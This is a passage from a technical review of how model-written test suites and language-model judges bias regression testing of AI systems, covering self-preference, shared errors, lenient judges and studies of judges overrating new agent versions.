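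Xu and colleagues think this kind of repair partly explains the advantage, but the evidence is weak. The published percentages imply that Gemini wrote 52 such texts in Aymara. Its own translations kept the repetition in 47 of them, and each rival's kept it in 49.

Filtering for variety reduced self-bias somewhat, but it did little about graders' bias toward their own translations. The researchers compared the 50 most varied of each model's 200 texts with 50 chosen at random. With MetricX-QE grading, Gemini's self-bias shrank from −0.207 on the random texts to −0.170 on the varied ones, and GPT's from −0.240 to −0.195, while Claude's went from −0.053 to +0.045. When the models also graded, Gemini's shrank from −0.342 to −0.250, but Claude's (−0.616 to −0.600) and GPT's (−0.256 to −0.265) hardly changed.

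Repetitive tests also provide less information than the same number of independent tests. Suppose a model writes 400 repair requests for the housing association, made up of 40 situations worded ten ways each. If outcomes within a situation have a correlation of 0.5, the standard formula for clustered samples gives an effective size of 400/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 73. That is too few to detect a moderate regression, though 400 independent requests would be enough.

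### Answer keys that repeat the writer's mistakes

*SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied tests whose questions, unlike translation tasks, have a single right answer. Seven models wrote both the questions and the answer key. To allow for differences in difficulty, the paper divides each model's score by the average score of a group of reference models on the same test. Self-bias is this ratio on the model's own test minus the ratio on a human-written benchmark. It averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding, or about 7 and 4 percentage points if the reference models average 70%.

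The researchers then estimated how much each possible cause contributed. To measure the effect of style, they had each model reword human questions and kept the human answer key. For topic choice, they used the model's own questions and had OpenAI's o3-mini reword and answer them in place of people. For wrong answer keys, they kept the human questions and used the model's answers as the key.

| Source of self-bias | Mathematics | Language understanding |
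|---|---|---|
| Style | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Choice of topics | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wrong answer keys | 0.092 | 0.055 |

The parts come from separate experiments and add up to more than the totals, but wrong answer keys clearly matter most. If a model answers a question with A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and writes the key with the same tendency, its answer matches its own key with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. A model with the opposite tendency matches that key only 42% of the time. These rates are the same whichever answer is correct. If B is correct and a new version has learned to give it 70% of the time, the new version has improved but scores 16 points lower than the old version on a key the old version wrote. The reversed ranking in Dorner and colleagues' case arises in the same way.

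In the proposed remedy, also called SILENCER, several models pool their lists of topics, reword one another's questions and compare their answers before settling on an answer key. An algorithm then combines their tests, giving more weight to those whose results agree with the results of the combined test. Across three tasks and two ways of generating tests, average self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009, and the correlation with scores on human-written benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

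Most of the reduction in self-bias came from mixing tests written by different models. In mathematics, the changes to topics, wording and keys lowered self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Merging the tests lowered it to 0.022, and the weights lowered it to 0.014. Some of this is dilution, since each model then wrote only a fraction of the questions. The remaining bias was 0.030 with three writers and 0.005 with seven. The answer keys improved little. According to o3-mini's grading, 87.7% were correct before and 89.2% after. Mixing would presumably help much less if all the writers came from one family and made the same mistakes.

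The human benchmarks may also favor some models. A statistical check found signs that two of the seven models had seen the human-written mathematics questions in training, and that four had seen the language-understanding questions. If so, their scores on those benchmarks are too high, which makes their self-bias look too small and the other models' self-bias look too large.

### When the answers come from somewhere else

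If wrong answer keys cause most of the bias, the bias should be small when the answers come from executed code or documents. Several benchmarks from 2026 fit this prediction, but not all do.

*DevBench* (2026), a set of coding tasks, has the cleanest design. Models from three families each wrote 684 candidate tasks. Models did not do significantly better on tasks written by their own family, once the analysis adjusted for each tested model's strength and for differences between the writers. The models ranked in nearly the same order on each writer's tasks, with correlations of at least 0.91. In *SemVerBench* (2026), which tests knowledge of software version rules, two programs determine the right answers. No model did significantly better on its own family's questions, and Gemini did about 14 points worse on its own. But with only 60 questions per family, the test could easily miss an advantage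 of a few points.

Gemini's result may only mean that it wrote harder questions. *BenchBench* (2026) found that most model families did slightly better on their own questions, while Claude and Qwen3 did worse. It warns that a family that writes hard questions will seem biased against itself. Separating bias from difficulty requires checking how other families did on the same questions.

*OenoBench* (Khudov, 2026) contains 3,266 multiple-choice questions about wine, most of which five models wrote from facts with a traceable source. Three Claude configurations scored 9 to 10 points higher on Claude's questions than on those by other models, while Gemini configurations scored 6 to 10 points lower on Gemini's questions. Gemini's questions were harder for every model, so its lower scores are not evidence of bias, but Claude's questions were easier only for Claude. Khudov suspects that traces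 of Claude's style remained in its questions after rewording. A model can therefore have an advantage on questions it wrote even when the facts come from outside the model.

Keeping model-generated facts out of a test is also harder than it seems. Khudov found that 19 of the 35 programs meant to collect facts from websites contained facts generated by a language model, and had to rebuild those programs. After nine automated checks on every question, all sixteen tested configurations still got the same 97 questions wrong, and a review found that 54 of these were defective.

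Individual models can show large effects even when the average is near zero. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *DynamicMCPBench*, tested agents on 750 tasks that involve external software tools and scored the results with a fixed program. On average, models did 0.5 points better on tasks written by models from their own family, but the differences ranged from −19.0 points for MiniMax-M3 to +28.2 for GPT-5.4 mini. These two extremes rest on few tasks, since the percentages are consistent with totals of only 25 and 46. Removing each model's own-family tasks barely changed the ranking, but GLM-5.1's score fell from 50.3% to 46.4%, a drop of 3.9 points, which is close to the 5-point regression that the housing association is trying to detect.

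### From rival models to successive versions

All of these experiments compare rivals, while a regression test compares relatives. If a_old and a_new are the advantages that the two versions have on a given suite, in percentage points, then

reported change = true change + (a_new − a_old).

Even a large bias in a fixed test suite doesn't distort the comparison if it affects both versions equally. But if the old version wrote the suite and the new one no longer shares its habits, the suite will favor the old version and make the new one look worse than it is. If the developer has the new version write a fresh suite, that suite will probably favor the new version, which can hide a real loss. Results from comparisons of rival models therefore apply here only if a model also has an advantage over its own predecessor on tests it wrote. That advantage could be much smaller, because the two share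 training data and methods.

The wine questions offer some indirect evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the Claude questions and gained 9.1 points on them, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model, gained 10.0. Most of the advantage would cancel in a comparison of these two, but if the estimates are treated as independent, the difference has a margin of about 5 points either way, enough to hide the association's regression. Qwen's figures look less reassuring. On questions written by Qwen 3.5, one Qwen 2.5 model gained 9.0 points and a larger one gained 2.0. The models in each family differ in size as well as version, so they are only a rough stand-in for successive releases.

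Kamiński and colleagues tested six Qwen models from generations 2.5 to 3.7. The two newest scored 7 to 8 points lower on tasks written by Qwen models than on the rest, and the other four scored 0 to 3 points lower. Qwen models wrote only about 91 of the tasks, so the difference could be due to chance.

Habits shared by a model family can also end abruptly with a new version. According to *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5 all dropped the test functions from Rust code they were asked to work with, while Opus 4.6 kept all 28. Haiku 3 preserved the tests embedded in Python documentation, Haiku 3.5 removed every one, and Haiku 4.5 preserved them again. Any advantage that models have on tests written by their own family may therefore cancel out when comparing two versions, but not when comparing the next two.

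None of these studies had two successive versions each write a test suite and then take both. *ReCatcher* (2025) compared releases and found, for example, that GPT-4o handled missing imports in code worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it did not examine the effect of who wrote the tests. The missing experiment would be simple. If the new version scored 5 points below the old one on the old version's suite but only 1 point below it on its own, 4 points of the gap would depend on which version wrote the suite. Differences in difficulty between the suites would largely cancel out, because both versions take both.

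Even that experiment would not reveal an ability that neither suite tests, and for this problem a model's tendency to avoid hard tasks matters more than its style. An old version that writes only tasks it can do causes little harm, since a task it always failed couldn't reveal a loss, but a new version that avoids tasks it can no longer do leaves out the ones that would expose the regression. *Ask-E* (2026) argues that automated benchmarks can only evaluate models weaker than the one that wrote them. That is a serious limit on measuring new abilities when the writer's answers serve as the answer key, but a smaller one on detecting regressions, because those tests check whether the new version can still do what the old one could.

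Selecting tasks that the old version fails creates the opposite problem. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) examined test sets from which a filter had removed examples that were easy for a particular model, and found that the remaining examples could be unfairly hard for models built on the same base. In a regression test, such a filter lowers the old version's score, and if it lowers the new version's score by less, the difference looks like progress. This is another reason to follow Martin's advice against choosing cases because today's model fails them.

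A different approach starts from the versions' answers instead of a finished list of tests. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026), a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers from two models and describes a difference between them. A statistical test then checks whether the difference is real. This can find changes that nobody thought to test for, if the prompts bring them out.

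### A trial of a tool that proposes the tests

Husain's trial of Anthropic's evaluation tool in September 2026 shows how the choice of tests can go wrong in ordinary use. Husain and a colleague accepted the test Claude recommended, on the rules for transferring a call, without having read any of the apartment-leasing conversations. They did this because they expected typical users to do the same.

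Claude then put the conversations into text files and asked them to report any wrong labels in a separate chat. Later it showed them only the number of cases under each label and asked whether they would have scored any differently, which they couldn't know without seeing the conversations. They eventually had Claude build a web page for the review. A reference label that someone approves without reading the conversation is weak evidence of whether the judge is right.

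The finished evaluator combined four checks, including whether the assistant asked for confirmation exactly once and whether it stayed silent during the transfer. A call passed only if it met all four. Husain would have preferred to test one failure at a time, and thought ordinary code could handle three of the four checks. The combined score can also hide a regression. If the old version breaks one rule in 10% of calls, and the new version fixes that but breaks another rule in 10%, both score 90%.

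Husain was nonetheless impressed by how many real problems the tool found, including faults in formatting and in handing callers over to staff that other automatic approaches had missed. It was the strongest result Husain had seen from a tool that looks for problems in a single pass. However, this was one trial on one application, and Husain teaches a course on evaluations and publishes a competing set of tools. Husain decided not to use the tool for now, but expects it to change soon because its developer has promised to act on the criticisms.

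## Experiments on what model judges favour and overlook

A judge from the same family as the tested model may favour that model's answers, or may make the same mistakes and so fail to notice them. Experiments have measured both problems and have also found errors common to judges from every family, such as a tendency to pass bad work.

### Preference for the judge's own family

A judge that gives its own answers high marks is not necessarily biased, because those answers may really be better. To separate quality from favouritism, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, compared judges' scores with human ratings. Nine GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral models each answered 596 prompts, and the same nine models graded the answers on six qualities, such as completeness, helpfulness and logical correctness. Three trained people also rated every answer. In simplified form,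 the researchers fitted

judge's score = judge's usual level + β × human score + bonus,

where the bonus is γ if the judge wrote the answer, λ if a relative wrote it, and zero otherwise. β shows how closely the judge follows the human ratings, γ is its self-preference and λ its family preference.

The GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, and judges from both families also favoured answers from related models. Llama and Mistral judges showed no family preference, and Llama 3 8B even marked its own answers down. The bias raised scores by only around 0.02, but most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1, and a gap of 0.02 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o would be about as large as the bias. The human ratings used for comparison were also imperfect, as agreement between raters, corrected for chance, averaged only 0.28. The pattern held when ratings from other models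 replaced the human ones.

In a regression test, a bonus that both versions receive cancels out, as test-writer bias does. If a third member of the family is the judge, both versions get λ and the comparison is fair. If the new version is the judge, it gets γ and its predecessor gets λ. A developer who uses the newest release as a judge before testing it would therefore favour that release whenever γ is larger than λ. Keeping the old version as judge would favour the old version instead, which could produce a false alarm but is less likely to hide a loss.

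Newer models still favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 medical questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight unlabelled answers. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did; the largest possible gap was seven. The average gap was 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.97 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.32 for the smaller of two Qwen models. Showing the judges which model wrote each answer slightly reduced the preference, so it does not depend on being told which answer is their own. Removing the grading criteria made almost no difference to the preference.

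The physicians' review of these answers was still incomplete, so each judge's verdicts could be compared only with those of the other models. A judge that ranked its own answer higher than the others did could occasionally be right. The result also depended on whether the judges scored or ranked the answers. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower (out of 5) than the other judges did, which on its own would suggest a bias against itself, but it ranked them 2.22 positions higher. It presumably gave low scores because it marks all answers strictly.

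Part of the explanation may be that judges favour text that is predictable to them. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of models whose weights anyone can download, and no judge graded its own text. Answers won more often when the judge came from the same family as the model that wrote them, by 3.4 percentage points for Llama and up to 8.4 for Gemma. On average, judges assigned each token (a word or piece of a word) about twice the probability when the answer came from their own family. Controlling for this difference shrank the family effect by 61%, although that does not prove that predictability causes the effect. If it does, a new version that writes very differently from its predecessor could get a smaller bonus from a judge in its family, and the two versions' bonuses would no longer cancel out.

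Awuni and colleagues also show that differences in answer quality can easily be mistaken for bias. When they kept the answers fixed and changed the judge, Qwen and Yi judges both favoured their own family's answers by 7.6 points. Comparing a Qwen judge's support for Qwen answers with its support for other families' answers suggests a preference of 16 points, while the same calculation for Yi shows none, because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

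Other results are mixed. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly lenient toward models from their own families. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) adjusted for human scores and found no preference for answers from Llama, Qwen3 or Sarvam, an Indian model family. Llama has shown no family preference in two of these studies and a small one in the third, so developers have to measure a judge's bias on their own task rather than rely on published results.

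### Mistakes that the judge shares

A judge can pass a related model's wrong answer, even without favouritism, if it would make the same mistake itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

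The researchers then used some of the models as judges, counting an answer as correct if it matched the judge's own. The error in the resulting score is

judged accuracy − true accuracy = share of questions where both give the same wrong answer − share where the model is right and the judge is wrong.

Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, in some cases especially those from the same developer, and underrated more accurate ones. This mechanism, measured here on real models, produces the reversed ranking that Dorner and colleagues described. The test is also harsher than ordinary grading, in which a judge that reads an explanation may notice that its own first answer was wrong.

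Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, came closer to ordinary grading. Nine judges read free-text answers from 39 models to difficult questions and decided, without an answer key, whether each was correct. The same questions in multiple-choice form supplied the models' true accuracy and a measure of how similar each model was to the judge:

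similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree by chance. Without this adjustment, two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time would look alike, since they would agree on at least 81% of questions.

Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Much of this correlation arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges. With accuracy held constant, it fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, so similarity accounted for roughly 12% to 42% of the remaining variation in scores. For the four largest judges, the range was 0.35 to 0.45. But Qwen2.5-72B still gave its small relative Qwen2.5-7B a score of 71% and Llama-3.1-70B only 67%, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice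 questions (51% against 41%).

The most troublesome mistake for a regression test is one that the old version, the new version and the judge all make. Suppose every model in a family treats a leak near a lamp as harmless if the lamp is switched off, and the housing association's old assistant therefore leaves out the electrical warning in 4% of relevant conversations and the new one in 9%. A judge that makes the same mistake accepts every omission and gives both versions full marks. The test misses the 5-point loss because J is 0 on exactly the tasks whose outcome changed. Showing the judge both answers side by side may not help, since a judge that treats the warning as unnecessary has no basis for preferring the answer that includes it.

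A fault that only the new version has is easier to catch, because the judge still marks down answers that omit the warning. If both versions make the mistake equally often, there is no regression to find, but the suite will rate the assistant safe at every release. If a later version no longer makes the mistake, the judge may mark it down for adding irrelevant warnings, and the developer could take the improvement for a regression.

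### Passing bad work

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school students. All 14 models then judged whether each comment was valid, and human experts did the same for the comments from six of the models. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. More than a quarter of the invalid comments were accepted by all 14 judges.

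The rate of agreement with the experts would not show this, because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. A judge with a TPR of 0.96 and an FPR of 0.75 agrees with the experts on about 91% of comments, and a judge that passed every comment would agree on 92.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5% of the invalid comments but passed only 83.8% of the valid ones, so it agreed with the experts on about 82%. Yet its J was 0.37, compared with 0.21 for the first judge.

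With a J of 0.21, a fall in the true pass rate from 95% to 90% appears as a fall of about one point. To detect it with separate samples, a developer would need about 7,500 answers per version, compared with about 430 for a perfect grader. These figures assume that the judge's error rates are the same for both versions.

The study tested older models on one hard task, in which a judge had to work out what the student intended, what the program did and whether the suggested repair would work. A check such as "gives a date for the plumber's visit" should be much easier. The prompt may also have encouraged the judges to accept comments, because it presented them as a teaching assistant's and its worked example showed a valid comment in full but no invalid one. The study is better evidence that overall agreement can hide a severe weakness than that a 2026 judge will miss three quarters of all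 faults.

### Length, citations and answer order

Judges also respond to features that have little to do with quality. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) list twelve such biases in *Justice or Prejudice*. They alter an answer without improving it, for instance by padding it or adding an invented book reference, and check whether the verdict changes.

A judge's preference for longer answers is hard to interpret because a longer answer may also be more complete. In the medical experiment by Ansari and colleagues, answers twice as long ranked 1.31 positions higher, even after the analysis controlled for which model wrote them. Spiliopoulou and colleagues also found that judges gave longer answers higher scores, but people did too, and the link practically vanished once the analysis controlled for the human ratings.

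Citations allow a cleaner test because a researcher can add them without changing the content. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, compared answers that differed only in source labels and similar decoration. The judges could declare a tie, but on general-knowledge questions GPT-5.5 chose the decorated answer 86% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash chose it about half the time. A new model version that displays more sources could therefore score higher with such a judge even if its reasoning had become worse.

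The order in which a judge sees two answers can affect its verdict more than their content does. In an experiment by Awuni and colleagues, the judges, which were older and fairly small models, reversed their verdict on 55% of pairs when the answers swapped places. Random choice could explain reversals on at most half the pairs. Ansari and colleagues tested newer models and found that correcting for an answer's place in the list did not change the measured self-preference.

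### Judging without the source material

Some errors cannot be detected from the answer alone. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a user asked what it typically costs to add a storey to a house. The assistant looked up three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information to say. A judge given only this careful-sounding reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When also given the passages, it identified a price range per square foot in one of them.

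The researchers tested three judges, whose prices differed 10- to 17-fold, on claims that people had checked against source documents. The judges' balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of good claims passed and the share of bad claims caught, was 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Since J is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, the source raised J from about 0.13–0.17 to 0.55–0.59. The worst judge with the source did far better than the best judge without it, so paying for a stronger judge does not make up for missing documents.

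A judge of the housing assistant would therefore need the tenancy record and the repairs policy as well as the conversation. Otherwise, a new version that starts promising a plumber within four hours, when the policy says 24, could get the same marks as before. The judge may not need every page. In one experiment, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% as many errors as it did with the whole source.

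A reference answer is not always a good substitute for the source. It helps when a question has one right answer, as in the mathematics grading by Zheng and colleagues. For news summaries, which can be good in many different ways, Kumar and colleagues measured precision, the share of the judge's complaints that point to a real fault. Giving the judge the article raised precision, but placing a correct reference summary beside the article cancelled 82% of that gain. Most numerical predictions from the paper's theory failed, so its measurements deserve more weight than its general account of judging.

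### Choosing another family or using a panel

Using a judge from another developer avoids self-preference and probably most family preference, but it does much less to reduce shared errors. In the larger of the two question sets that Kim and colleagues studied, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by only 2 percentage points after adjusting for accuracy. Average agreement was 60%, compared with 33% expected by chance, so nearly all of the agreement above chance also exists between models from different developers. On the leaderboard with 349 models, a shared developer added 7 points and a shared base architecture another 8. In both sets, more accurate models shared more errors, and Goel and colleagues found the same trend.

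*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared low-cost language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with two classifiers that return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. In the cases where a classifier was most confident but disagreed with the human label, the language models usually repeated its error. They did so in 96% of verdicts for the classifier Jev and 87% for Perplexity's Decider, whereas independent errors would have given about 50% and 48%. More expensive models from the same three developers repeated the errors too.

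Some of these may not be real errors. The judges gave lower marks than the human raters on most of the rating scales, possibly because the raters followed unwritten conventions. If so, the judges would be less wrong than they appear, but still not independent of one another.

Shared errors also limit what a panel can do. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine judges from seven families tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had labelled each item. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39 on the main dataset, and the standard formula for correlated votes gives

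effective number of judges = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

With the same correlation, no number of additional judges could raise this above about 2.6.

| Dataset | Accuracy of the nine-judge panel | Accuracy of the best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |

All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the MNLI items, and their unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time. More elaborate ways of combining the votes barely helped. Human raters were not fully independent either, with an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8 on the same measure, so some of the correlation comes from ambiguous items. A panel is still useful when nobody knows which judge is best, because it beat the average MNLI judge, which was right only about 67.5% of the time.

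Majority voting does little to correct for judges that accept too much, because most of the voters are lenient. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the majority caught only 19% of invalid comments, while a rule that rejected a comment when any four of the 14 judges objected caught 31%. After the researchers repaired missing verdicts, the largest error in a model's estimated pass rate was 2.8 percentage points with this veto and 4.8 with the majority. The estimates are this close to the true rates largely because wrongly rejected good comments offset wrongly accepted bad ones. The veto's J is still only 0.26, so the measured difference between two versions would be only about a quarter of the real one.

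Awuni and colleagues found that changing the mix of model families on a panel altered 18.5% of pairwise results compared with a panel that weighted every family equally. A developer who replaces a panel member between releases could therefore see scores change for that reason alone.

### Corrections that turn differences into ties

A developer can also keep the judge and try to correct its bias, for example by telling it to ignore citations and formatting. Zhao and colleagues tested five increasingly strict instructions of this kind. Under the strictest ones, worse answers no longer won by displaying more sources, and judges still recognised plainly wrong answers at least 93% of the time.

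Stricter instructions made the judges less likely to choose the better answer in a test of 100 pairs. Both answers in each pair reached the right conclusion, but one left out or weakened a step in the supporting evidence. Two human annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 of the pairs. With the plainest instruction, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the complete answer every time. With the second strictest, Claude chose it 71.5% of the time and DeepSeek V4-Flash 79%, and almost all the remaining verdicts were ties. With the strictest, Claude's rate fell to 11% and GPT-5.5's to 2%. The strictest instruction was a stress test that practically required ties, but the second strictest resembles advice that a careful developer might give.

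A regression often looks like those pairs. For example, the new assistant still books the plumber but no longer explains why the tenant should avoid the light switch. If the judge returns a tie, the test shows no change, and a developer who has just removed a known bias has extra reason to trust that result.

Averaging over both answer orders has a milder form of the same problem. It cancels a preference for whichever answer comes first, but any verdict that reverses when the order is swapped becomes a tie, even if one answer was better. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, this would have discarded the information in more than half the pairs. Averaging is still worth doing, but a high rate of ties may mean that the judge cannot tell the versions apart rather than that they are equally good.

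Zhao and colleagues recovered the lost differences by splitting the judging into two steps. The model first rewrites each answer as a record of its conclusion, supporting steps and omissions, without the decoration, and then compares the records in a separate call. With this process, the commercial judges chose the more complete answer 97% to 100% of the time. It costs more than five times as much as a single call. It also does some of the grading before the comparison, because the record notes missing support, so the researchers present it as a way of auditing judges and not as a finished replacement.

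Statistical correction avoids ties, but it needs labels. Jain and colleagues estimated each judge's error rates from experts' labels on other models' feedback. With labels for five models, their estimate of the sixth model's pass rate was off by 1.2 points on average. That is good for a single score, but four of the six models had true pass rates within 0.7 points of each other, so the method could not have ranked them reliably. The method also assumes that a judge's error rates are the same whichever model wrote the answer, and Fiedler's example showed how badly a comparison can go wrong when they differ.

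### The case for using the same model

The AI Evals FAQ's *Can I use the same model for both the main task* (2025), on Husain's website, takes a more relaxed view. It says that using the same model for the main task and for judging is usually fine, because the two tasks are different. It puts more weight on how well the judge's verdicts match human labels. The guide recommends narrow yes-or-no questions, on which it says developers can usually reach good agreement by revising the judge's prompt. It asks them to check the judge's TPR and its TNR (the share of bad outputs it rejects) on held-out labelled examples, and to try another model if the judge fails that check.

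This is a reasonable answer to much of the evidence on favouritism. A judge has much less room for taste when answering "Did the assistant warn about electricity?" than when ranking medical answers in general. Measuring TPR and TNR separately would also have revealed the faults of the judges in the Python study, whatever their family. Since unrelated judges share so many errors, a judge from the same family that has passed a good check may be safer than an unrelated one that nobody has checked.

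Narrow questions do not entirely remove self-preference, though. Ansari and colleagues cite work by Pombal and colleagues in which it persisted even with objective yes-or-no criteria. The labels must also come from people who would notice the mistakes that models in the same family share.

The check has to include enough failures as well. If 7.5% of answers are bad, as in the Python study, a random sample of 100 contains about seven or eight bad answers. A judge that catches 80% of bad answers overall could easily catch anywhere from half to all of the ones in that sample. With 50 bad answers, the margin of error is about 11 points either way. A developer can measure TNR more precisely by adding failures from old bug reports, but those come from earlier versions, so some of the labelled failures must come from the new release to support a claim about it.

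## Checks of coding and service judges as the agent changes

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, the September 2026 paper behind several of the formulas above, is the most direct attempt to measure how much a judge's error rates change from one version of an agent to the next. Li kept the judges and their prompts fixed, changed the agent, and compared the verdicts with reference results. An agent here is a language model together with the software, called a scaffold, that lets it run commands, edit files or use other tools.

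### Three judges and 20 version pairs

The main data come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. An agent writes a patch (a proposed change to the code), which counts as resolving the issue if it passes the project's own tests. Li took 35 public submissions that used the same scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, and studied their patches for 250 of the issues. Before collecting any verdicts, Li chose 20 pairs of successive versions. Twelve were model upgrades, such as GPT-5 to GPT-5.1. The other eight changed the scaffold, the amount of reasoning, or the model's size or specialisation.

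GPT-5 mini, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash judged every patch. They received the project's name, the issue and the patch, but not the tests or the steps the agent had taken. Claude Opus 5.5 was meant to be a fourth judge, but it stopped responding after 87% of the requests, so the main results cover three judges and 20 pairs, or 60 combinations.

A judge can have different error rates on two agents even if it treats them alike, because the agents fail different tasks. If a new version fails mostly on issues where bad patches are hard to spot, the judge will accept more of its failures. To separate this effect from agent-specific error, Li compared patches for the same issue that had the same test result. Li used the judge's verdicts on other agents' patches to predict how it should score each version, and attributed any remaining error to the agent.

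All three judges treated agents differently on the same issues. The agent-specific error in a comparison averaged 6.4 points in absolute size, compared with 3.5 for error from task mix, which here includes the ordinary shrinkage of differences. Version-dependent error was detectable in 32 of the 60 combinations, compared with about 1% for a simulated judge that treated all agents alike. This version-dependent error added an average of 6.8 points in the new version's favour. Shrinkage offset about 4 of those points, so the judges made new versions look 2.8 points better than they were.

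### Stronger agents' failures are more convincing

The judges accepted many bad patches. The median false acceptance rate across the 35 agents was 66% for both Gemini and GPT-5 mini and 40% for GPT-6 Sol. Gemini's rate ranged from 7.5% to 95% across agents, though some of that spread is chance, because the best agents produced few bad patches to judge.

Most of the pattern follows the agents' ability. The more issues an agent resolved, the more often the judges accepted its failed patches, even compared with other agents' failures on the same issues (an average rank correlation of 0.82). Judges accepted failed patches from the stronger half of agents 21 to 26 points more often than those from the weaker half. They also accepted the stronger agents' good patches more often, but that increase was smaller, so overall they were worse at telling those agents' good and bad patches apart.

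Li found the same pattern in eight configurations of another coding agent, OpenHands, with a correlation of 0.94, but the test used the same 250 issues. The pattern also appeared in 1,106 recorded attempts at web tasks by four agents, where experts had labelled the attempts. Fifteen automatic evaluators accepted the strongest agent's failures 5.0 points more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, and accepted the weakest agent's failures 6.7 points less often.

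Nobody has yet explained why. One possible reason is that capable agents describe their work persuasively. Li tested this with a randomised experiment in which the judge sometimes also saw the agent's closing message. Seeing the message changed false acceptance by between −1.5 and +0.6 points, and none of these changes was distinguishable from zero. Another possible reason is that stronger agents' failures are near misses. Judges did accept failed web attempts more often when other agents had solved the task, but they accepted failed coding attempts less often when other agents had solved the task.

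If the pattern holds between versions, a judge would exaggerate the decline of a new version that is weaker across the board, because its failures should be less convincing. That mistake is fairly safe. A release that is better overall but has lost a particular skill is more dangerous, because the judge may treat its failures in that area as leniently as the rest. Li's data can't be used to test this, since they compare overall ability and not separate skills.

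### Upgrades that the tests could not confirm

The judges ranked the 35 agents fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.79 against the tests. Release decisions were less reliable. Li counted a version as better or worse when the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero, and treated the comparison as inconclusive otherwise. In 11 of the 60 combinations, the decision based on the judge differed from the one based on the tests. In three of these, the judge missed an upgrade established by the test results, and in the other eight, its scores showed an upgrade that the test results could not establish.

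For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was run with a different scaffold and settings, the share of issues it resolved changed by −0.4 points, with an interval from −5.2 to +4.4. The judges GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol estimated changes of +8.0 and +9.6 points, both with intervals that excluded zero, so a developer relying on either judge would have reported a clear improvement.

The eight declared upgrades may be real, since six of them also showed a small gain on the tests. The rate of disagreement, 11 out of 60, is not high either. A simulated judge that treated all agents alike disagreed with the tests in about a third of cases, because shrinkage turns real differences into inconclusive ones. The real judges mostly erred in the other direction, towards too much confidence in the new version.

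The pairs included very few regressions. On the tests, nine new versions were significantly better and none was significantly worse by Li's intervals. Only four scored lower, and only GPT-5 mini fell by more than two points, from 62.4% to 56.4%, when it moved to a newer scaffold. A rough calculation from the published figures gives an interval of about −11.5 to −0.5 points for that drop, so it is at least borderline significant. The study is therefore good evidence that judges can inflate gains, but weak evidence about how often they hide losses.

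The tests make mistakes too. Li had GPT-5.5 re-examine a sample of patches using the maintainers' fix for reference. It disputed the test result for 41 of 175 failed patches that most judges had accepted, and in 18 of those 41 it concluded that the tests required details missing from the issue. It also disputed the result for 86 of 175 passing patches that most judges had rejected. Some of the judges' apparent errors are therefore probably correct verdicts. However, the disputed failures were no more common among stronger agents, so they don't seem to explain the pattern. GPT-5.5 could also make the same mistakes as the judges. Li prepared 489 patches for two human reviewers, but neither had labelled any when the paper appeared.

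The study has a single author, who keeps its code and the individual verdicts private, so other researchers can't easily recheck the numbers. The judges also saw only a patch, and a judge that can run the code might do much better.

### What reused calibration and paired audits achieved

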